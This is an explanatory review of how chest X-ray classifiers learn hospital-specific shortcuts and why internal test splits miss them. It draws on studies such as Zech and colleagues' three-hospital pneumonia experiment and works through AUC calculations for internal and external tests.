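# Testing Shortcut Corrections in Medical Imaging Models at New Hospitals

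## What are a shortcut, an internal test and an external test?

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and estimates, for each disease on a fixed list, how likely it is that the image shows that disease. Most classifiers are neural networks. Researchers don't specify what pneumonia looks like, but supply many thousands of images with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to those answers. A hospital could use the classifier's estimates to move urgent cases to the top of a radiologist's reading list.

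A network can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. Images from different hospitals differ in ways unrelated to illness, and some hospitals have far more sick patients than others, so a network that detects where an image came from has a useful clue to the diagnosis. It will do well on more images from the same hospitals but may do badly elsewhere. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed many corrections, which are changes to the data, the images or the training meant to stop a network from using such clues. Testing whether they work requires images from hospitals that had no part in the training.

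### From radiology reports to a trained network

Training a model requires an answer, or label, for every image, and paying radiologists to label a hundred thousand images by hand costs too much. Researchers usually take the labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time instead. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) did this in *ChestX-ray8* at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They searched the hospital's archive for reports that mentioned any of eight chest diseases and used two text-mining tools to find the disease names. They then used hand-written grammatical rules to remove mentions that the radiologist had negated ("clear of pneumothorax") or hedged ("may represent"), and the remaining mentions became the labels. They later extended the list to 14 findings and renamed the collection ChestX-ray14. These labels record a program's interpretation of a radiologist's report,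 so they may not match a confirmed diagnosis.

The best-known classifier built on that collection is CheXNet (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). The team started with a 121-layer network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and shrank each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels. For pneumonia, the label $y$ is 1 or 0, and the network outputs a probability $p$. The loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, equals $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0. For an image with pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30. Only 1,353 of the 112,120 images carry the pneumonia label, so the team weighted the loss to make each positive image count roughly eighty times as much as a negative one. Training adjusted the network's weights slightly after each batch of 16 images to lower the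 loss, and the team kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

Plain training of this sort goes by the name empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training images, whatever hospital they came from:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta$ the network. The sum has no term for the hospital or for whether an image feature has any medical meaning, so ERM favors using any feature that lowers the average loss.

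### The public collections

Six public collections recur in the research on this problem. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labelled radiographs from Stanford Hospital with a rule-based program that can mark a finding as uncertain as well as present or absent. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) ran that program and a second one, NegBio, on the reports of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. In *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019), physicians labelled 27% of the reports from a hospital in Alicante, and a text network trained on those reports labelled the rest.

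De la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues (2020) used laboratory records to select patients for the fifth collection, *BIMCV COVID-19+*. They included every chest image taken between late February and mid-April 2020 of patients in Spain's Valencian Region who had at least one positive PCR or antibody test for the virus. The region's medical image bank, BIMCV, has since enlarged the collection. Because every patient in it tested positive, anyone training a COVID-19 detector on it needs images of uninfected patients from another source. The oldest and smallest of the six collections comes from Indiana, from two hospital systems according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, and human annotators coded its reports.

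| Collection | Place | Size | Labelling method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | Text mining of reports; rules drop negated and hedged mentions | Wang and colleagues; Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, Massachusetts | 377,110 images, 227,827 studies | Two rule-based programs applied to reports | Johnson and colleagues |
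| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | One rule-based program, with an "uncertain" label | Irvin and colleagues |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | Over 160,000 images, 67,000 patients | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest | Bustos and colleagues |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ | Valencian Region, Spain (11 hospitals at first) | 1,311 patients at first; 56,171 X-ray studies after three releases | Positive laboratory test; a neural network extracts findings from reports | de la Iglesia Vayá and colleagues; BIMCV |
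| Indiana (OpenI) | Indiana | 7,470 images, 3,955 reports | Human annotators working from reports | *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* |

### Site, prevalence and shortcut

An image's site is the hospital, laboratory, department or dataset it came from. Prevalence is the share of images in a dataset that show the disease, and it varies widely between sites. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, appears in 38.6% of its CheXpert images, 20.0% of MIMIC-CXR, 11.9% of the NIH images and 5.9% of PadChest.

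Sites also leave traces on their images, and any trace that reveals the site is a site signature. One example is the laterality marker, a metal token or printed letter that shows left and right on a radiograph, which hospitals make in different styles. Sites also process their files differently. Johnson and colleagues spread out the grey levels of every image to raise contrast and saved the results as compressed JPEG files, while Wang and colleagues resized theirs to 1024 by 1024 bitmaps. Printed text can also remain on the image. When Johnson and colleagues had annotators check 6,900 radiographs for leftover patient details, the annotators found text such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit).

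Confounding by site occurs when the site affects both how an image looks and how likely the patient is to be ill. A marker style and a disease are then correlated in the pooled data, though neither affects the other. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, so the link can break elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Yang and colleagues use it for correlations in the data that lack a clinical basis, and give the hospital as one example. They also point out that information can be present inside a network without affecting its predictions. A site signature therefore does harm only if the network's predictions depend on it.

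An invented example shows how the dependence arises. Hospital A contributes 100 radiographs, 40 of which show pneumonia, and Hospital B contributes 100, of which 10 do. A network that cannot read lungs has an average loss of 0.56 if it outputs the overall prevalence, 0.25, for every image. If it can tell the hospitals apart by their markers and outputs 0.40 for A and 0.10 for B, its average loss falls to 0.50. ERM will therefore push the network towards using the markers, even when the network has some skill at reading lungs, as long as the markers still lower the loss.

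### Scoring a model, and where the test images come from

The usual score for a classifier is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy case in which the model gives the diseased case the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The invented example has 50 diseased and 150 healthy images, which make 7,500 pairs. The network that detects only the hospital ranks a pair correctly when the diseased image is from A and the healthy one is from B (40 × 90 = 3,600 pairs). It ranks the reverse pairs incorrectly (10 × 60 = 600) and ties on the other 3,300. Ties count as half, so its AUC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70, although within either hospital it does no better than chance.

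How useful such a number is depends on where the test images came from. Researchers normally split a collection into training data, tuning (or validation) data for choosing settings, and test data that they leave alone until the end. Rajpurkar and colleagues made sure that no patient appeared in more than one of these sets. They ran an internal test, which uses images of new patients from the same site that supplied the training data. An external test uses images from a site that supplied no training or tuning data, and a hospital that researchers keep out of both for this purpose is a held-out hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, drew the same contrast for their study of three hospital systems. A team can easily break the condition on tuning data. If it trains ten models and publishes the one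 that did best at the new hospital, it has used that hospital's images to choose the model. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing their models on data from the training site alone.

The generalization gap is the internal score minus the external score. Suppose the network in the example also learns to read lungs well enough to rank 75% of pairs correctly within any one hospital, but still scores every image from A above every image from B. On an internal test of A and B together, its AUC is (3,600 + 0.75 × 3,300) / 7,500 = 0.81. At an external Hospital C, the markers were not in the training data and shift every score by the same amount, so only the lung reading affects the ranking. The AUC there is 0.75, and the gap is 0.06. If a correction removes the hospital shortcut completely and leaves the lung reading unchanged, the internal AUC drops to 0.75 and the gap disappears, but the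 external AUC stays at 0.75 and patients at C get no better readings. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence for a correction unless the external score has also risen.

### Why a model can do worse elsewhere

Broken shortcuts are one cause of a lower external score, and there are at least two others that have nothing to do with them.

Patients may differ between hospitals. Yang and colleagues report that people over 80 make up 0.9% of the NIH images and 22.6% of PadChest. Position also matters, because the same disease looks different in different postures. Bustos and colleagues explain that fluid around the lung collects at the bottom with a curved upper edge when a patient stands, but spreads into a diffuse haze without that edge when the patient lies down. A beam that enters from the front, common for patients too ill to stand, also makes the heart look bigger than it is. A network could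 fail on such images simply because its training data included few of them. This kind of failure can overlap with shortcut use, though, because the bed view can itself become a shortcut if the sickest patients are the ones whom technicians X-ray in bed.

Label definitions may differ too. If a radiologist writes that an opacity could be atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) or pneumonia, the program of Irvin and colleagues would mark both as uncertain. Wang and colleagues designed their rules to discard both mentions as hedged. Bustos and colleagues, whose physicians labelled every diagnosis on a list of possibilities, would count both as present. These differences can have a large effect on prevalence. In the CheXpert training set, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and another 8.3% are uncertain, so the prevalence is 2.4% if a researcher counts the uncertain studies as negative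 and 10.8% if the researcher counts them as positive. Pneumonia is an awkward label in any case because, as Bustos and colleagues stress, doctors diagnose it from symptoms and laboratory tests as well as the image, and their judgement varies.

The labelling programs also have a generalization gap. When Wang and colleagues checked their 14-finding version against human annotators, 89% of its pneumonia labels were correct on NIH reports and 44% on Indiana reports. The Indiana figure is rough, because an earlier check on that collection had only 40 pneumonia reports, but a network's external score can clearly fall because the labels are less accurate. COVID-19 labels come from laboratory tests, which raises a different problem. De la Iglesia Vayá and colleagues give the example of a patient who had a radiograph and a negative PCR test on 17 March 2020, and a positive PCR only on 20 March. They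 also note that many infected patients have no visible lesions.

A shortcut is broken when the link between the feature and the disease held at the training sites but does not hold at the new one. In the invented example, this lowered the AUC by 0.06 because C's markers carried no information. The drop could be larger if C had one wing with few pneumonia cases that used A's markers and another with many cases that used B's. The network would then rank patients in the first wing as more likely to have pneumonia than patients in the second, and the AUC could fall below what the network would reach by reading the lungs alone. Corrections for shortcuts address only the part of a drop that comes from broken shortcuts, and a single external score does not separate that part from the rest. Zech and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their study, because the public data did not let them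 fully assess what else lay behind the differences between hospitals.

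## How did pneumonia classifiers learn to recognise the hospital?

CheXNet's internal test used NIH data, so it did not measure how well the classifier worked at other hospitals. In 2018 Zech and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and tested it on data from elsewhere. As far as they knew, nobody had yet checked whether a neural network for radiographs performs as well on outside data.

### Five comparisons across three hospital systems

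The team gathered 158,323 frontal radiographs: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient care network. The Mount Sinai and Indiana archives also held side views with unreliable view labels, so the team first trained a network to filter out the side views.

The pneumonia classifier was a DenseNet-121 with the same design and starting weights as CheXNet. Zech and colleagues trained it on nine findings at once because they expected the extra findings to improve training, but they scored it only on pneumonia. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. At each of these two sites, they used 70% of patients for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for internal testing. They used no Indiana images for training or tuning on the pneumonia task. Each single-site model could therefore be tested at two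 outside sites and the pooled model at one, which gives five natural comparisons.

| Training site | Internal AUC | External site | External AUC | Generalization gap | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.055 | < 0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | 0.025 | 0.580 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | 0.085 | < 0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | 0.046 | 0.273 |
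| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | 0.116 | 0.001 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model were equally good on both test sets. Three of the five drops are statistically significant. The other two are at Indiana, where only 39 images show pneumonia, so their lack of significance is weak evidence that those models transferred well.

The pooled model had the best internal score and the largest gap between its internal and Indiana results. It still had the highest AUC of the three models at Indiana, although the confidence intervals overlap, so pooling may not have hurt patients there. But its internal score overstated how well it would work at Indiana. When the team set the cut-off on each test set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the pooled model correctly cleared 70.6% of the pneumonia-free images in the internal test and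 23.0% of those at Indiana. A hospital that bought the model based on its internal score would get far more false alarms than it had planned for.

These drops can't all have the same cause. When every training image comes from one hospital, the hospital can't help predict the label. A model trained only on NIH images could not have learned to associate Mount Sinai with pneumonia, so its drop at Mount Sinai must come from different patients, different labels or cues that vary within NIH. Only the pooled model could use the difference between hospitals, and its scores suggest that it did. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, close to the single-site models' scores. It reached 0.931 only when the test mixed the two hospitals, and ranking by hospital alone scores 0.861 on that mixture.

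### Markers, corners and the rest of the image

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system from the radiograph alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). For Indiana, which supplied far fewer training images, it was right for 737 of 771 (95.59%). The researchers also examined the directions along which the networks' internal features varied most from image to image, and found that the hospital system accounted for more of that variation than pneumonia did.

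They then looked for the parts of the image that gave the hospital away. The last convolutional layer of the network reduces an image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell $(i,j)$ holds a list of feature values. Zech and colleagues applied the network's final weights to one cell at a time, which gives a score $Y_{i,j}$ for each hospital system, and turned the scores into a probability:

$$P_{i,j}(\text{NIH}) = \frac{e^{Y_{i,j}^{\text{NIH}}}}{e^{Y_{i,j}^{\text{NIH}}} + e^{Y_{i,j}^{\text{MSH}}} + e^{Y_{i,j}^{\text{IU}}}}$$

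The corners of the image contributed most strongly to the network's identification of the hospital. On individual images, the most influential spot was often the metal laterality marker at the edge of the field of view. But the network did not need the marker. Across 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells in the image grid were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% probability, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. Zech and colleagues suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

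The cell counts may not show which part of the image the network used, because by the last layer it has mixed information from across the image. A cell over the middle of the chest can therefore reflect a marker in the corner. Cutting the corners out before training is a cleaner test, and other researchers have since run it.

### Two departments of one hospital

Training a model only on a hospital's own patients, for use at that hospital, may not avoid the problem, because its images can also reveal which department they came from. Zech and colleagues tested for such differences between departments using Mount Sinai's portable radiographs, which technicians take at the bedside with a mobile machine. A network trained to distinguish inpatient ward images from emergency department images correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set.

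The team found the explanation only afterwards, by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and they had distinctive printed text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. The make of the scanner therefore indicated where an image was taken. It also helped predict pneumonia, which appeared in 41.1% of portable images from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

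Zech and colleagues did not test whether their Mount Sinai pneumonia model relied on this difference. If it did, that would have raised its score on an internal test at Mount Sinai, because the test images come from the same two departments and manufacturers.

### Why the hospital predicts pneumonia at all

Pneumonia appears in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Zech and colleagues attribute the difference to both the patients and the labels.

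Mount Sinai's patients were sicker than those at NIH and Indiana. Of the 39,574 Mount Sinai images with a recorded machine type, 31,838 (80%) were taken on portable machines, and most of these showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana images were of outpatients. NIH does not report its mix of inpatients and outpatients, but Zech and colleagues think it probably included many outpatients, because its pneumonia rate is close to Indiana's. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, with a mean age of 63, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 at Indiana.

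The labelling at Mount Sinai was also looser. The hospital had no labels, so the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program on them to label the rest. They counted a report as positive if the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, whereas the NIH rules discard such mentions.

The high rate seems to come from the annotators' standard and the patients, not from mistakes by the labelling program. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the same study, describes a test on 122 reports, 41 of which human annotators had marked as pneumonia. The program missed 7 of those and wrongly flagged 7 others, so its total was also 41, or 34%. The study could not determine how much the annotators' standard and the patients each contributed.

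A hospital's pneumonia rate may be higher because its patients are sicker or because its labelling rule is looser. A doctor would take into account that a patient is on a ward, where pneumonia is more likely, but a looser labelling rule gives no information about a patient's lungs. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) rewards a network equally for using either difference. To test how much the size of the difference in rates matters, Zech and colleagues built training sets with chosen pneumonia rates at each hospital. The internal score was higher when the rates differed.

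### Newer networks and cleaner images

The site signature persists with newer networks and more careful preparation of the images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a DenseNet-161 to identify which of four public collections a radiograph came from: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 or PadChest. They used only images in which the beam enters from the back, so the network could not rely on some collections having more bedside images. It achieved an overall F1 score of 0.993, where the score combines missed and false identifications and equals 1.0 when there are none. The network identified 89.7% of the images from CheXpert, the hardest collection to recognise.

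The images in that test still had their printed text and markers. Dack and Dai (2025) removed most of these in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of the same four collections, gave them the same file format, compression factor and size, cropped each to a box around the lungs, and covered the top two corners with black squares. Random guessing would identify an image's collection about 25% of the time. A ResNet50, a common network design from 2015, reached an F1 score of 99.28 out of 100, and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches, reached 95.43. The ResNet50 still scored 98.96 when Dack and Dai blanked out everything except the lungs, heart and nearby vessels.

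In further tests, cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the fine texture within each patch, barely lowered the score, to 97.81. Shuffling every pixel, which also destroys the texture and keeps only the mix of grey levels, lowered it to 62.52. Thirteen kinds of random change to intensity and texture during training, a common way to make networks less sensitive to such details, lowered the score by only about one point. Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture drive the bias and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The second claim seems too strong, because the ResNet50 scored 88.62 on images that contained only thin outlines of the organs, and the lungs fill noticeably more of the picture in PadChest than in the other three collections. Removing markers, corners and background therefore still leaves a network many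 cues to where an image came from.

The network may be partly recognising changes made by the people who published the collections. For example, Johnson and colleagues applied contrast stretching to MIMIC-CXR, and saving all four collections in one format can't undo it. Where such traces come from makes no difference to a disease classifier trained on the pooled collections, because they still correlate with the disease rate. It does matter for claims about hospitals, since a radiograph straight from a scanner in Boston would not have the MIMIC-CXR processing.

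A model's ability to identify the collection an image came from is also a poor guide to why models fail on other collections. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs to detect disease, using one collection at a time. Those trained on MIMIC-CXR had AUCs between 0.760 and 0.893 on new MIMIC-CXR patients and between 0.498 and 0.582 on CheXpert, so some were no better than guessing. They link such drops to dataset signatures, but a model trained on a single collection had no other collection to compare it with. Differences in image processing or labels are at least as likely to explain the drops. When two radiologists reviewed 20 CheXpert images labelled as pneumonia, one agreed with the label on 7 and the other on 3.

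### Vision-language models

Many recent classifiers are vision-language models, which learn from radiographs and their reports. A common type follows CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network to give matching outputs for an image and its description. Such a model can detect a disease without further training. The user compares the image with two phrases, such as "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", and takes the closer match.

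Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of these models on pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on a radiograph. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax cases had drains, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which could barely detect pneumothorax at all. Unlike a laterality marker, a drain is a sign of treatment and exists at every hospital. As Zech and colleagues had pointed out, a model that relies on drains might transfer well between hospitals and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

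The same team showed that simple classifiers could predict a patient's sex, age and, less reliably, race from the models' internal outputs. Like Yang and colleagues, they warned that the models may not use that information to detect disease. Similarly, a model may not use the hospital site even if classifiers can detect it from the model's outputs. For brain scans, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) adds a control by running its probes on an untrained network with random weights.

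Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six models, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze its image network, a ResNet-50, and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of the 16 building blocks and one at the end. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts the disease from the network's output at that point. The team then tracked the probes' confidence, meaning how far the predicted probability lies from 0.5. Boland and colleagues had earlier planted artificial shortcuts in training images and found that noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in early layers, while a small red square affected it in later ones. Pedersen and colleagues expected scanner differences to behave like the noise and drains like the square.

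The drain result for pneumothorax in the NIH images fitted that expectation. Confidence stayed low until block 13 and then rose, and among patients without pneumothorax it rose more for those with a drain. The effect on the score was modest. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found 0.940 and 0.770 for an ordinary DenseNet-121. Faulty drain labels may hide part of the effect. For patients without pneumothorax, the labels came from another network, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five standout images, three labelled as drain-free had a drain.

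The scanner test used PadChest, whose images come from machines made by Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company. In the training data, an enlarged heart was about equally common on both makes (9.3% and 8.7%), and the confidence curves showed no sign of a shortcut. Pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common on the Philips images (0.64% against 0.08%), and confidence jumped at block 3, early in the network, as it had with Boland's noise. The AUCs also suggest a shortcut. The final probe scored 0.875 on all the images together, but only 0.801 on the Philips images and 0.852 on the others. The Mount Sinai and NIH model also had a higher pooled score than it did on either group alone.

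These results depend on 82 pneumothorax cases in the test set, 4 of them from Imaging Dynamics machines. Images from those machines also carry an "R" marker in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues call the evidence too weak to show whether the cue was spread over the image or confined to one spot. Neither they nor Sourget and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model can identify the hospital an image came from.

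## Why does an internal test split miss the shortcut?

The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on patients it had not been trained on. This test did not expose the shortcut because the test patients came from the same two hospitals in roughly the same proportions, so a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia as well as it had in the training set.

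### What a split copies

Researchers can split a collection by image or by patient. If they split by image, two radiographs of one person can land on opposite sides, and a network that has memorised that person's anatomy gets credit for it. Splitting by patient prevents this, but neither kind of split changes how disease and hospital go together. In the invented example of the two hospitals, 40 of A's 100 images show pneumonia and 10 of B's 100 do. A random fifth of the collection would hold about 20 images from each hospital, with pneumonia in 8 of A's and 2 of B's. A network that detects only the hospital scores 0.70 on this test, exactly as it does on the whole collection. For a site $s$ and a label $y$, a random split gives, apart from chance,

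$$P_{\text{test}}(s, y) = P_{\text{train}}(s, y)$$

A new hospital has a value of $s$ that never occurred in training, so a score that depends on this equation doesn't measure the model's performance there.

Cross-validation repeats the split. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts (folds), trains five times with a different fold left out each time, and averages the five test scores. The result depends less on a single random split, but each fold is still a random sample from the same hospitals. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) points out that cross-validation spreads differences in how hospitals acquire data evenly across the folds, so it can't show what happens when those differences change.

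Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured this error using 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained on four sources and compared the AUC at the fifth with the AUC predicted by cross-validation on the four. For their residual network, ordinary four-fold cross-validation overestimated the AUC by 0.112 on average. When each fold was one whole source, the average error was −0.006. For the other three models, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC by 0.040 to 0.068, while the source-by-source version was within 0.03 of the actual AUC.

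The source-by-source estimates were close only on average. For the residual network, their errors had a standard deviation of 0.137 across the five sources, so a single estimate could be far off. Cross-validation also overestimated the performance of nearly every model that Leinonen and colleagues trained on one source alone. Those models could not have learned to tell sources apart, so part of the overestimate must come from differences in patients and diagnostic habits, or from cues that vary within one source.

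The Kermany dataset, a popular collection of children's chest radiographs, provides an extreme case. Its publishers split it into 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a set of decision trees to detect pneumonia using only properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, size in bytes and JPEG compression settings, and no pixels. In five-fold cross-validation on the training images, the trees reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of diseased and healthy images that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. On the official test images, the same method scored 0.496.

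The official test images differ from the training images, but the published metadata don't explain why, and the test images aren't known to come from another hospital. A classifier could tell healthy training images from healthy test images with an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.542 for the same check on the team's own training and validation images, across both classes. Some published studies merge all the images and split them again at random, so about nine in ten of their test images would come from the part of the collection in which file properties reveal the diagnosis. A neural network receives pixels, not file sizes, so this doesn't prove that any published network used the cue, but resizing and compression can leave traces in the pixels.

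### How this differs from overfitting

Overfitting, in the ordinary sense, means that a network learns chance patterns in its training images that don't recur in other images from the same source. An internal test exposes this well, because the training score keeps improving while the score on held-back images stalls or falls. Zech and colleagues guarded against it in the usual way, by checking the loss on the tuning patients after each pass through the training data and stopping once three passes had brought no improvement.

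A marker style that goes with a high pneumonia rate in the training images has the same link to pneumonia in the tuning and test images. Learning that link therefore lowers the tuning loss, and early stopping keeps the weights that use it. Zech and colleagues contrast their network, which did well internally and worse elsewhere, with one trained indefinitely, which would do badly on both internal and external data.

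More patients from the same two hospitals would give the network more examples of the shortcut, even though more data is the usual remedy for overfitting. They would also make the misleading score look more certain. On 30,450 internal test images, the model's AUC was 0.931 (95% confidence interval 0.927 to 0.936), but at Indiana it was 0.815.

### The pairs behind 0.931

The AUC is a share of pairs, so it can be broken down by where the two images in each pair come from. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues did this in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (2014) for a model that predicts death after a head injury, using 2,081 patients from 35 European centres. They argued that pairs from the same centre matter most, because a doctor chooses whom to treat among the patients of one centre. Their model scored 0.80 on all pairs and about 0.77 on average within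 centres, so mixing centres made little difference.

It made a large difference in the pneumonia data. Zech and colleagues did not publish a breakdown, but their figures allow an approximate one. The joint test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. Applying the pneumonia prevalences of the full datasets, 34.2% and 1.2%, gives about 2,870 images with pneumonia and 5,520 without from Mount Sinai, and about 265 with and 21,800 without from NIH. The shares of pairs below and the 98% in the last column are calculated from these rounded figures.

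| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of all pairs | Ranking by hospital alone | Pooled model ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Always correct | About 98%, both cross-hospital rows together |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Always wrong | (included in the row above) |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | Tie | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | Tie | 73.3% |

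In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right without using any information about the lungs. With ties counting as half, its AUC is 0.731 + (0.185 + 0.067) / 2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for such a rule. The small difference probably arises because pneumonia was slightly more common among the Mount Sinai test patients than in the full dataset. The accuracy figures for that test set imply a pneumonia rate of about 36%, and using that rate gives an AUC of 0.861.

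The same shares show how the pooled model reached 0.931. Its AUC is the average of its scores on the different pairs, weighted by their shares, and only the score $x$ on cross-hospital pairs is unknown:

$$0.931 \approx 0.185 \times 0.805 + 0.067 \times 0.733 + 0.748\,x$$

This gives $x \approx 0.98$. The rule that uses only the hospital also ranks about 98% of cross-hospital pairs correctly (73.1 of every 74.8). If the pooled model had ranked cross-hospital pairs only as well as it ranked pairs inside Mount Sinai, its joint AUC would have been about 0.80.

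Not all of that excess has to come from the shortcut. Zech and colleagues ran their single-hospital models on the joint test set, where the Mount Sinai model scored 0.862 and the NIH model scored 0.773. By the same arithmetic, the models would score about 89% and 79% on cross-hospital pairs. Neither model could have learned which hospital has more pneumonia, since each was trained on images from only one. Sick inpatients at Mount Sinai may be easier to tell from NIH patients, or the Mount Sinai model may have linked bedside images with pneumonia, and few NIH images resemble those. The hospital shortcut could therefore account for as little as the increase from 89% to 98%.

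If a collection records which hospital each image came from, a team can report the AUC within each hospital without new data. The pooled model's two within-hospital AUCs were both closer to its Indiana AUC than its joint AUC was, although the Indiana AUC is uncertain (0.745 to 0.885). Within-hospital AUCs still don't show whether the model relies on a link that exists inside one hospital, such as the one between scanner make and pneumonia on Mount Sinai's portable images.

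### Estimating the external score from shuffled images

Ong Ly and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the external AUC without external images or site labels. They assume that disease appears in the structure of an image, meaning the arrangement of light and dark into lungs, heart and lesions, and that this relationship holds across hospitals. The overall mix of brightness levels, however, depends heavily on the scanner and its settings. If a network can still detect the disease from this mix alone, it is probably using a cue from the way the hospital acquired the image.

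The method has three steps:

1. Train a network in the normal way and measure its AUC on an internal test set, $P_{\text{source}}$.
2. Reset the network and train it again on images whose pixels are in random order, with a new order for every image on every pass. Measure its AUC on shuffled test images, $P_{\text{shuffled}}$. Each image keeps its histogram (the number of pixels at each brightness), but no anatomy survives.
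3. Subtract whatever the shuffled network achieved beyond guessing:

$$P_{\text{est}} = P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

If the shuffled network is no better than chance, the estimate equals the internal AUC. The same idea works for other data. The team shuffled the time points of ECGs and lung sounds, and shuffled the words and letters of hospital discharge notes. In all, they compared the estimate with a real external AUC in eleven cases.

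| Training data | External data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
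| COVID-19 radiographs (public collection) | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung-scarring CT, diagnostic scans | Radiotherapy planning scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
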